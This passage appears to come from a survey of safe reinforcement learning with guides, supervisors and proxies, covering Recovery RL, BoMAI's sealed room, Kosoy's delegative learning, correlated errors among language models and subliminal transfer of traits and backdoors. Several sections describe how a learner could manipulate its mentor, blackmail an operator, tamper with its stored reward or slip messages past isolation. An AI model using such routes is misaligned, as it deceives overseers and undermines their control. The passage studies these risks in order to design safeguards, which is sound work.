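Here r is the ordinary reward and π_g(a | s) is the probability that the guide would choose action a in state s. The weight β rises while the learner exceeds the safety limit and falls once the learner becomes safe. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 3.9. If β is 1, the less likely action has to bring 3.9 more reward to be worthwhile, but if β is 0.1, it needs only 0.39 more.

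The tests used three versions of a task in Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot crosses a flat map to reach a target. The hardest version had eight hazards and a vase, whose positions changed with each episode. With the takeover rule, training stayed within the safety limit throughout in all three versions. Learners that started from scratch exceeded the limit early on, and in the hardest version they never became safe. The gradual hand-over also exceeded the limit in the two harder versions.

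The method Peng and colleagues used for driving was equally safe during training and had the advantage of an expert trained on the actual task. But the learner it produced was not safe on its own, whereas the learner trained with the guide was. When Yang and colleagues gave a learner a safe pre-trained policy and let it continue alone, it soon broke the limit. When the guide took every action, training was safe, but the learner did not find a safe, effective policy, much like the passive learners in the tandem experiments.

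Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task if its actions have the same expected safety costs in both. Most of the practical difficulty is in meeting that condition. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the guide may brake too late. The comparison also leaves out accidents during the guide's own training. Yang and colleagues argue that one guide can serve many later tasks, which spreads the burden of training it.

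### Letting the learner take over earlier and earlier

A guide can also reduce how much the learner has to explore. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the guide is any existing policy that does better than chance. It plays the first h steps of an episode, and the learner plays the rest. At the start of training, h is the length of the whole episode. Each time the guide and learner together reach a set level of performance, h falls, until the learner plays the whole episode.

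Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. If a guide makes the first 19 choices correctly, the learner succeeds half the time and soon learns the last step. The guide then stops after 18 choices, and the learner has only one new step to learn.

Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without a guide, simple exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A guide that visits the states the best policy would visit reduces this growth to polynomial, even if it does not choose the best actions in those states.

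The benefit was largest when there was little data to train the guide. In one simulated grasping task, the guide learned by imitating just 20 demonstrations. The guided learner scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for imitation alone and 0 for a learner that added the demonstrations to its training data. In a maze of medium difficulty, guided learners that started from 100,000 recorded steps scored 87, compared with 33 for the same learning method without a guide. With a million recorded steps, both scored over 90. On a door-opening task with the full dataset, the guided learner did worse than the unguided one, scoring 29 compared with 50.

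These experiments measured how fast the learners improved and how well they finally performed, not how many accidents they had. Whether a jump-start makes training safer depends on where the danger is. The learner first acts alone at the end of the task, so this approach could suit flying a helicopter if takeoff is hard and landing is easy. If landing is the dangerous part, the learner faces it first, with no one to take over. The test for giving the learner more control also measures overall performance, so a learner could pass it while having occasional serious accidents. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a poor guide could cause harm in high-risk fields such as robotics.

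### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) divide the learner into two policies. The task policy is trained to earn reward without regard for safety. The recovery policy is trained only to avoid violations, such as hitting an obstacle, and takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky.

A third component, the safety critic, estimates that risk:

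Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s is already a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ reduces the weight of distant violations. If a violation is certain to occur in k steps, the estimate is γᵏ. With γ = 0.8, it is about 0.33 five steps before a violation and 0.26 six steps before. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy therefore takes over five steps before the violation. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic's estimates no longer distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

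The critic has to be trained on examples of violations to predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these examples before training, for instance by deliberately steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. Someone has to cause these violations, but they can choose mild ones under controlled conditions. On a task of pulling one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Without this early training, the method did much worse.

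When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy still stores the action it proposed, with no penalty. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded. But a task policy trained this way may be safe only under supervision, like the car that learns to steer right near the edge of the road.

The tests covered six simulated tasks and a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio

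(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and about 3 times better on the physical robot. It also outperformed a learner that ignored safety. But very different records can get the same score. A robot with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 violations. Where one violation could kill a patient, only the number of violations matters, and the recovery policy did not reduce it to zero.

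In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the critic could be used to call a human instead. That would help only if the warning came early enough for the human to do better. In the block task, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than one that reacted without planning, so poor recovery actions caused some of the failures.

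### When the teacher is not the better driver

Peng and colleagues' rule blocks actions the expert would be unlikely to choose, and so assumes that those actions are worse. Under this rule, a cautious expert that always stays behind slow vehicles would block every attempt to overtake, even if the learner could do it safely.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, replaced this rule with one based on results. The teacher takes over if

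V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε

V(s) is the expected total reward if the teacher drives from now on. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the learner takes action a first and the teacher drives afterwards. Suppose staying behind a lorry is worth 50, starting to overtake is worth 55, steering off the road is worth 20, and ε is 2. The teacher lets the learner overtake but stops it from leaving the road.

Even this rule depends on the teacher's skill, because Q is calculated as if the teacher will finish whatever the learner begins. A teacher that cannot complete an overtake may give the first move a low value and block it.

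The program estimates these values from runs in which the teacher drives with some random variation. Several networks learn from the same data, and the teacher also takes over when they disagree strongly. The method therefore relies on accurate value estimates instead of a correct teacher, or at least on the networks disagreeing when the estimates are wrong. If all the networks overrate an action that is missing from the data, neither check will stop it.

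Xue and colleagues prove a limit on harm during training. Let J be the average total reward and C the average total number of violations, with later steps counting for less in both. The subscript t stands for the teacher driving alone and b for the teacher and learner together. If the designers subtract w from the reward for each violation before comparing values, then

C_b ≤ C_t + X/w + (J_b − J_t)/w

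where X = (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), β measures how much the teacher intervenes and γ is the discount factor. The limit follows from the fact that the joint score J_b − w·C_b can fall at most X below the teacher's own score.

With β = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, X is 4. Suppose the teacher averages 1 violation and the pair earns 10 more reward than the teacher would. If w is 2, the limit is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 violations. If w is 10, the limit is 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. The limit rises as the learner earns more reward, because the rule lets it trade safety for reward at the rate the designers set.

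The limit in Xue and colleagues' safety guarantee includes the teacher's own violations, although they describe the guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's performance. A teacher that crashes often can still help a learner become a good driver, but the formula guarantees little safety during training. The formula also assumes exact values, which the program does not have.

Xue and colleagues tested teachers of high, medium and low ability in the MetaDrive simulator. Their learner performed about equally well with each after fewer than 200,000 steps, and surpassed the weaker teachers. Learners trained with Peng and colleagues' older method did much worse when the teacher was weak. With a medium teacher, Xue and colleagues' learner also had fewer crashes and lane departures in total during training than two standard learners exploring alone. The results were less clear on other simulated tasks,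 and the older method did best at balancing a pendulum. The new method also needs access to the reward, which a human supervisor does not need.

Researchers have reported similar gains with simpler teachers. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019) found that controllers of widely varying ability could speed up learning, but left open how the controller's quality affects the final result. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), the learner outperforms its teacher, a modestly tuned, hand-engineered controller like one an industrial plant might already have. The researchers note that a specialist could probably build a better controller for every task, so outperforming the ones they used is a modest standard.

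### Learning when to yield control

In all these methods, the learner trains with the program that protects it. In the real world, a learner may have to work with an expert it has never trained with. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* and call it Learning to Yield and Request Control. The agent trains without an expert. During testing it enters a changed environment, where it must decide when to act and when to let a human or artificial expert take over. Each call to the expert carries a penalty.

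The agent has never seen the expert act, so it cannot learn from experience which situations the expert would handle better. Suppose its developers have it ask the expert in unfamiliar situations, and set the threshold so that it would ask on 5% of training steps. That rate doesn't predict how often it will ask once conditions change. If the lighting changes, every image may look unfamiliar, and the agent will ask all the time. But if someone swaps two chemicals in identical bottles, it will never ask, because nothing will look unfamiliar.

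Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench, a public benchmark for comparing solutions, with simulated experts, several kinds of environments, and existing methods as a baseline. They also propose a way to validate a rule for yielding control before using it. Simulated experts make tests easy to repeat, but a rule that works with them still has to be tested with the experts it will actually call, because a human may need ten seconds to understand a situation that a program responds to at once.

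### Are language models the missing surrogates?

Hibbard's surrogates have to converse with people and behave sensibly in situations nobody listed in advance. The instructors, guides and recovery policies above can do neither, since each handles only narrow tasks such as landing or steering. A language model is an obvious candidate because it can hold a conversation, follow written instructions and give reasons for a choice.

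A trained program could be an adviser that suggests actions, a supervisor that blocks the learner's actions, or a stand-in that acts in the learner's place. Bad advice does harm only if the learner follows it. A supervisor does harm when it misses a danger the learner has created, and it can slow learning by blocking harmless actions. A stand-in, the role used in Hibbard's design, must be the most reliable because all its mistakes affect the world directly.

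The proofs about asking for help do not require the helper to have general intelligence. Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, even in states that only the learner would create. Plaut and colleagues' mentor must follow a fixed policy whose actions remain safe in similar situations. A language model could fail that condition if it gave opposite answers to two descriptions of the same scene, however much it knew. Replacing the model with a newer version during training would also change the policy.

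Broad test scores cannot show that a model meets these conditions. Suppose a model makes the right decision 99% of the time, and one in a hundred of its mistakes is fatal. Its risk per decision is then 1 in 10,000, and its chance of making 10,000 decisions without a fatal mistake is about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a risk of about 1 in a million per decision. To establish a risk that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 million independent decisions without a fatal mistake. Those decisions would also have to come from the kinds of situations the model will face, including the awkward ones that a half-trained learner creates.

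The lunar lander's instructor came close to this rate, with about one failure per million training steps, but only in a single simulated task where people had designed the trigger zones and the simulator carried out rescues perfectly. That result can't be used to estimate a language model's failure rate. A model that converses fluently is more like the surrogate Hibbard described, but he also assumed that the surrogate would be safe. Developers would have to measure a model's safety separately in each role and setting.

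## How independent must proxies be, and what may pass between them and the learner?

A test of one language model in one role does not show how a thousand copies of it would behave together, or how they would affect a learner that studies them. Influence can pass from the learner to its proxies, from one proxy to another, and from the proxies back to the learner. Designers can limit each of these kinds of influence, but the learner needs some of them to learn.

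### Asking for help is an action

A learner that asks a mentor to act has still done something. When Kosoy's learner delegates in state s by choosing ⊥, the probability that the next state is t is

P(t | s, ⊥) = Σ υ(c | s) · T(t | s, c)

The sum runs over every action c. The mentor takes action c in state s with probability υ(c | s), and that action leads to state t with probability T(t | s, c). The learner does not choose c, but its earlier actions help determine s, so it can influence what the mentor does.

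Suppose a hospital robot decides how much of a patient's file to show a nurse before asking her to choose between two drugs. She chooses drug A 10% of the time when she sees the full file and 60% of the time when she sees only the summary page. If the robot earns more reward when the patient gets drug A, it can make that choice six times as likely by showing only the summary page, even though nothing on that page is false.

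An ordinary reinforcement learner with "ask" among its actions would learn to ask whenever asking increases its reward. The driving learner that headed for the edge of the road to make a human take over had learned something similar. Kosoy's learner delegates only when it isn't confident that an action is safe, so it does not choose its queries for their effects. Her theorem also allows the learner some influence over where the mentor takes over, because it requires the mentor to avoid traps in every state.

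The mentor in this model has a fixed policy that depends only on the present state. A real nurse who has already answered forty questions that night may answer the next one carelessly. Designers could count her tiredness as part of the state, but the model would then require her to avoid traps even when exhausted, and the learner to observe how tired she was.

### Mentors who stop being reliable

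A learner could also permanently damage the mentor's judgement or the reward signal. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives three examples of how a human mentor might become "corrupt": the channel that carries the human's data to the AI is sabotaged, the human is manipulated, or somebody or something else replaces the human. In Kosoy's 2017 setting, both the mentor and the reward signal become unreliable in a corrupt state.

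Suppose a pharmacist scores a learner's work from 0 to 1 each day. Honest work earns 0.7, but a certain flattering message would persuade her to enter 1 every day from then on. Over 1,000 days, sending the message earns a total of about 1,000 and honest work earns 700, so a learner that maximises its score sends the message. Kosoy's proof replaces every corrupt state with a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever. Sending the message then earns nothing, so the learner does better by working honestly.

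The learner still has to find out which states are corrupt. It has to learn this from the mentor's example, because its rewards look excellent in a corrupt state. Kosoy therefore assumes that an uncorrupted mentor never takes an action that leads to a corrupt state. When the learner is unsure about such a message, it delegates to the pharmacist. If she would never send the message herself, the learner sees her do something else and puts less weight on hypotheses in which the message is harmless.

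This assumption is hard to satisfy because people damage their own judgement even without a machine's influence, for example by working too long or by no longer checking a source that has always been right so far. The theory also treats states as either corrupt or uncorrupt, whereas judgement usually deteriorates gradually. Kosoy has suggested limiting how far the learner's policy may depart from the mentor's, so that any corruption would build up slowly.

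Her earlier setting is stricter still. The mentor must avoid corruption as if the learner would follow the worst possible policy once corruption occurred. Kosoy calls this "much too strong", since by then the learner might know enough to detect the corruption and carry on without the mentor. The learner must also be able to avoid corruption for a long time while still earning most of the available reward, which is impossible in a job that nobody can do well without relying on someone who is easy to mislead.

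The diary that Kosoy proposed, in which the mentor and the learner explain their reasoning, gives the learner another way to influence the mentor. The learner is allowed to write only explanations that the mentor could have written, which rules out some kinds of manipulation. But it could still write down every argument the mentor might think of for a plan, and leave out all the arguments against it. Kosoy accepts that the diary is not a sufficient defence by itself, and hopes to strengthen it with a form of debate.

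### BoMAI's sealed room

BoMAI's design is meant to remove the learner's motive for influencing the outside world, so that safety doesn't depend on people resisting its influence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives an extended account of the design. BoMAI's human mentor is a different person from its *operator*, who sits in a locked room with the computer, reads BoMAI's text on a screen, types replies and enters the rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

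BoMAI's text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves. By then it has received all the rewards for the current episode, which are the only ones it tries to maximise. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step 40 to carry out some plan. BoMAI loses the rewards for the other 60 steps, and the plan's results come too late to affect its rewards for that episode.

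BoMAI cannot use queries to steer the mentor for its own benefit. Before each episode, a formula and a random draw decide whether the mentor will act in it, so the part of BoMAI that maximises reward has no "ask" action. Its behaviour in one episode can change how often the mentor acts later, but it gains nothing from later episodes. However, the mentor must be inside the sealed room, because it needs to see what the operator has typed in order to choose sensible actions. If the mentor were elsewhere, that information would leave the room during the episode.

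In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a layer of concrete, a second near-vacuum and more concrete, all inside a cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If sensors detect a pressure rise in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues believe a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

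Even perfect walls would not be enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work and acts on what it believes about them. It could believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both models fit the record equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. A learner that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects does not by itself guarantee reassuring behaviour.

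They respond by changing BoMAI's prior probabilities. Each candidate model has a small workspace for use during an episode and an unlimited one for use between episodes. A model has to produce its predicted rewards during the episode, so if those rewards depend on what BoMAI's actions cause outside, it has to work out the outside events in the small workspace. The prior multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of that workspace. With β = 0.1, a model that needs five extra units starts with a weight 100,000 times smaller.

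As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. A model is harmless in this sense if its predicted rewards do not depend on events outside the room caused by the current episode's actions. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not harmless needs more workspace than the true model. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared the sizes of ten standard test environments with the sizes of the smallest neural networks that performed well in them. Larger environments generally needed wider networks, but the relation was loose. Two versions of a walking task, both with 24 measurements of the robot's state, used networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. The comparison is also only a rough stand-in for testing the assumption, which concerns the workspace needed to model the outside world as well as the room. Cohen and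 colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the assumption holds.

The theorem does not give the number of episodes that must pass before BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. They expect this to happen long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans there.

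The seal also leaves the operator exposed to BoMAI. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI has an incentive to offer a convincing one, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error. For example, a team could ask in the next episode for the best argument that the solution will fail. In another version, two AI systems in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early.

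Blackmail is a more serious worry. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator enters high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That reply is weaker when the operator plans to act on BoMAI's advice. BoMAI may have no motive to make a bridge collapse, but a persuasive, mistaken design could still kill people.

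### When many proxies fail together

Hibbard keeps his surrogates apart so that none of them can build up a model of society, but separation also has a statistical purpose. Suppose each of 1,000 proxies has a 0.001 chance of committing a harmful act on any given day. The expected number of harmful acts is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per day whether or not the proxies fail independently, but independence affects how those acts are spread over time.

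| | Each proxy fails independently | One shared cause makes all of them fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful acts per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no harmful act | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more harmful acts | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a 100-day trial shows no harm | Practically zero | 90% |

If the failures are independent, people can deal with one or two incidents a day while the other proxies keep working. If the failures share a cause, no proxy does harm for an average of about two years and nine months, and then all 1,000 do harm on the same day, which is harder to deal with.

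A shared cause of failure is also harder to find by testing. In a 100-day trial, independent proxies would commit about 100 harmful acts, so the developers would notice the problem. Proxies with a shared cause of failure would have a 90% chance of committing none in the same trial.

Real proxies would probably fall in between. If a tenth of each proxy's risk came from a shared cause, all of them would fail together about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. The average number of harmful acts would still be almost exactly one a day, so the average would not reveal the shared cause.

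A ban on communication prevents proxies from misleading each other or making plans together. They can still make the same mistakes if they share a trained network, receive the same faulty software update, or misread the same instruction. Designers also cannot assume that a ban works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. A developer could test the separation by giving one proxy an invented fact and checking whether any other proxy uses it.

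### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies does less to avoid a shared cause than developers might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

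Models with the same developer or a similar architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

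These results weaken the natural safeguard of calling a human whenever two models disagree. At the 60% rate, that safeguard would catch only 40% of the questions that both models got wrong. The same problem affects a pair of supervisors. If each misses one danger in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same danger about once in 10,000 cases. If half of each supervisor's misses have a shared cause, both miss it about once in 200 cases, or 50 times as often.

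The measurements come from answers to test questions and judgements about job applicants, so they do not show how often proxies would commit harmful acts together. They do suggest that developers should measure how often their proxies fail at the same time, rather than assume that proxies from different companies are independent.

### Traits hidden in the data

The learner has to receive a record of what the proxies did, and that record may carry more than information about the world. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one language model can pick up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*.

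*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produces unrelated data, such as continuations of the number sequence "845, 778, 982". The researchers train a "student" model on these data, which never mention cats. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

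People could read every line of such a record and find nothing to remove. Traits other than a favourite animal can also pass this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites studies in which students acquired capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from separate random weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also summarises later work by Schrodi and colleagues on how the trait passes to the student. Most of the numbers would be the same whatever animal the teacher preferred, but at a few points teachers with different preferences would produce different numbers. Hiding those points from the student during training mostly removed the effect.

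*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a direction in the network's internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love cats pushes its activity in a certain direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's activity in a similar direction. Traits that researchers could not produce by pushing a model's activity directly did not pass to students.

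The same paper tested transfer between two unrelated families of open models, OLMo and Qwen. The table shows how often the student named the animal in 5,000 answers.

| Teacher and student | Animal | Student's usual rate | After training on the teacher's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
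| Qwen to OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The largest increase was 1.3 percentage points, and in four of the six cases the student named the animal less often than before. The researchers concluded that the trait did not transfer.

Building the learner and its proxies from different base models would therefore be a simple precaution, but later evidence makes it less secure. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. Transfer was sometimes stronger in one direction, so a test in one direction may not predict the result in the other. The experiments used base models, which have not been further trained as chat assistants, and this may partly explain why the results differ from those for OLMo and Qwen. The paper also cites a study in which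 preferences passed between model families through ordinary written text, even after researchers had filtered it.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. In its tests of 30 traits, the strength of transfer varied considerably from trait to trait, but related traits formed consistent clusters. A developer who checked a learner only for the exact trait they worried about could therefore miss a related one. The title of the LoRA paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the danger depends partly on how developers train the learner.

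All these students learned to reproduce their teachers' output, so the results bear most directly on learners that imitate their proxies. Hibbard's learner looks for a program that predicts what follows the surrogates' actions, and the experiments do not show whether traits could pass to it in the same way. If a learner imitates proxies built from its own base model, even a list of steering angles might pass on a trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a partial check for learners trained with LoRA. It identified traits from the changes in the student's weights, without needing the student's training data.

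### Evidence that the learner cannot request

Hibbard's learner sends its surrogates nothing while it is learning, so it cannot steer them, but it also cannot ask them to try an action missing from its record. This makes similar surrogates a problem, because besides failing together, they produce a less informative record. For example, the learner may need to know what happens when a patient takes half the usual dose of a drug. A thousand surrogates with varied habits, each trying this on one day in 10,000, would supply an example about every ten days. If the surrogates were instead copies of one model that always gave the full dose, the learner might never see an example, however many copies were added.

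Keeping the proxies apart has a similar drawback. A proxy that discovers that two cleaning products produce a poisonous gas cannot warn the others. If 1,000 proxies each have to find this out for themselves, there could be 1,000 accidents instead of one.

In BoMAI's room, the learner can ask the operator for anything, but the operator can't leave to run an experiment without ending the episode. The result could help only in a later episode, and BoMAI maximizes reward only in the current one. Ending the episode when the operator leaves therefore removes BoMAI's incentive to request such experiments, along with its incentive to manipulate the outside world. BoMAI depends on the mentor's episodes for evidence it would not seek itself.

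A compromise would be to let the learner choose from a fixed list of requests that people have approved in advance. A choice from 1,000 requests conveys about 10 bits of information, which leaves no room for arguments or flattery. The learner could still influence its proxies through what it asked for and when, as the hospital robot did by choosing a page. The list would also leave out situations its designers never thought of, and those may be where the learner most needs evidence. A learner free to write its own requests could describe such situations, but it could also write requests meant to persuade.

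## What does it cost to let others act?

Letting another agent act takes attention, time and money, and it deprives the learner of some knowledge. Reducing one of these losses can leave the others unchanged. If ten people watch ten copies of a learner, they finish ten times sooner, but the total hours of attention and the wages stay the same. Slowing a game so that a person can keep up, as in the Atari experiments, makes supervision possible but delays the learning. The lost knowledge is whatever the learner would have discovered by trying things that its proxies avoid.

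### The labour behind a trained blocker

To train a program like the Atari Blocker, a human has to supply examples of catastrophic actions. If a fraction r of the learner's proposed steps is catastrophic, the human sees one every 1/r steps on average. To collect N examples at t seconds per step, someone must therefore watch for about

labour = t · N / r

With N = 1,000, r = one in a million and one second a step, someone would have to watch for a billion seconds, or about 32 years without a break. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 139 years. At $40 an hour, the wages would be about $11 million, nearly all of it for time when the learner does nothing wrong.

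Saunders and colleagues use the same formula for their experiments, with ρ in place of 1/r. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The human time therefore comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours.

The total was low because the learner was clumsy at first, and a clumsy learner produces examples faster than a safe one. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was still catastrophic. If the researchers had started with a learner that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

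Harder games would take even more human labour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character can die by walking off a ledge, and a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching this would take a person at least a year. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per observation, it would take two and a half years. They also point out that all their catastrophes could happen at the start of a game. If the human had needed to wait for the learner to reach Level 2 of Road Runner, the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude.

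People need at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation, so most of the reduction in human labour has to come from judging fewer observations. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers N, and a learner that seeks out catastrophes early, while the human is there to stop them, raises r. Seeking them out early need not cause more accidents. If the human misses 1% of attempts, collecting 1,000 examples leads to about ten accidents whether the attempts come quickly or slowly, provided the human stays equally alert. A learner that needs less experience could increase or reduce the labour, since it reaches dangerous places sooner but also learns to avoid them sooner.

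Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting the human take breaks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human could return whenever the learner is about to enter a new room. The program that calls the human back would then have to catch every new kind of danger. If the environment allows delays, the program could block any suspicious action and leave the human to judge it later. Asking people to explain why they blocked an action would take longer per example but might reduce the number of examples needed. A learner with a good model of the world might work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid some substances that no human has touched.

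Prakash and colleagues tested a related idea by using a model-based learner to generate the blocker's training data. On their island grid, the blocker judged 78% of test actions correctly after 500 supervised steps, while a blocker trained on an ordinary learner's data needed 1,000 steps to do as well. Between 500 and 750 steps, however, the first blocker's overall accuracy rose to 85% while the share of dangerous actions it caught fell from 100% to 92%. A team that ended human supervision based on overall accuracy alone could therefore have done so when the blocker was missing more dangerous actions than before.

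### Why a falling query rate can still mean a lot of work

A mentor who acts only on request doesn't have to judge every step, but may still receive many requests. If a learner asks for help at step t with probability 1/√t, it makes about 2√T requests over T steps.

| Steps so far | Chance of asking at this step | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 20,000 |

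The total number of requests grows without limit even though the rate of requests shrinks towards zero. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 answers take about 167 hours. If the learner takes one step a second and cannot wait for an answer, someone also has to be on call for all 100 million steps, which is more than three years. The proven bounds on the request rate for learners in complex worlds fall more slowly, so they would allow many more requests.

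The learner asks for help most often early on, because almost every situation is new to it. In this example it makes about 19 requests in its first 100 steps, but only one per 1,000 steps around the millionth step. Experiments with physical robots show a similar pattern. *UniIntervene++* reports that people took over mainly during early exploration, when the robot's policy was still likely to lead it into unsafe states. On a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%, with two automated helpers in control the rest of the time.

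The early hours of supervision are the most tiring, but they also yield the most examples for training a blocker, because that is when the learner attempts the most catastrophes.

### What studies have measured

Published figures for human effort vary widely, from about 50 minutes for the HACO driving learner to 170 hours for the ReQueST agent.

Many robot studies report only how long people had control, which can be much less than the time they had to pay attention. *UniIntervene++* compares methods on five tasks with a physical robot arm. With HIL-SERL, where a person corrects the robot by hand, humans controlled 54% of the training steps on average, and 77% for towel folding. With the automated helpers, the human share fell to 0.77%.

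Training on the ring task took 131 minutes. Humans controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, compared with about 51 minutes at HIL-SERL's rate. Most of the saving was in time spent operating the controls, because someone still had to be ready to take over for the whole 131 minutes.

These counts also combine takeovers for safety with takeovers for ordinary help. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* took over when they thought the robot was failing or progressing too slowly, and in the logs, progress was indeed slower than usual just before they did. The number of these takeovers is therefore a poor estimate of how much human effort it would take only to prevent accidents.

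### The price of a demonstration

When proxies take every action, someone has to do the work of producing all the learner's data. For robots, people usually do this by *teleoperation*, which means controlling the robot remotely while a computer saves the camera images and commands. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel. Each demonstration took 36 to 65 seconds of an operator's time, including resets and pauses, and yielded 11 to 28 seconds of data.

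One estimate puts the labour in North America at about $290 per usable hour of data. It is based on a wage of $40 an hour, plus 45% for supervision and quality checks, with a quarter of the demonstrations discarded and $0.30 per usable demonstration for processing. For example, a demonstration that takes 50 seconds of work costs $0.56 in wages and $0.81 with supervision and quality checks. Discarding a quarter of the demonstrations raises this to $1.07 per usable one, and processing brings it to $1.37. If each yields 20 seconds of data, an hour takes 180 of them and costs about $247, roughly six times the operator's hourly wage.

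This is a rough estimate that Zhang and colleagues made with the help of an AI model and one vendor's cost breakdown. Other plausible assumptions give figures from $190 to $520. The estimate also leaves out the robot, the premises and the operator's training. A Chinese company quoted them about $117 an hour for a complete service. Their own system, which generates demonstrations in simulation and makes them look like real video, produced the first hour for $107 on average.

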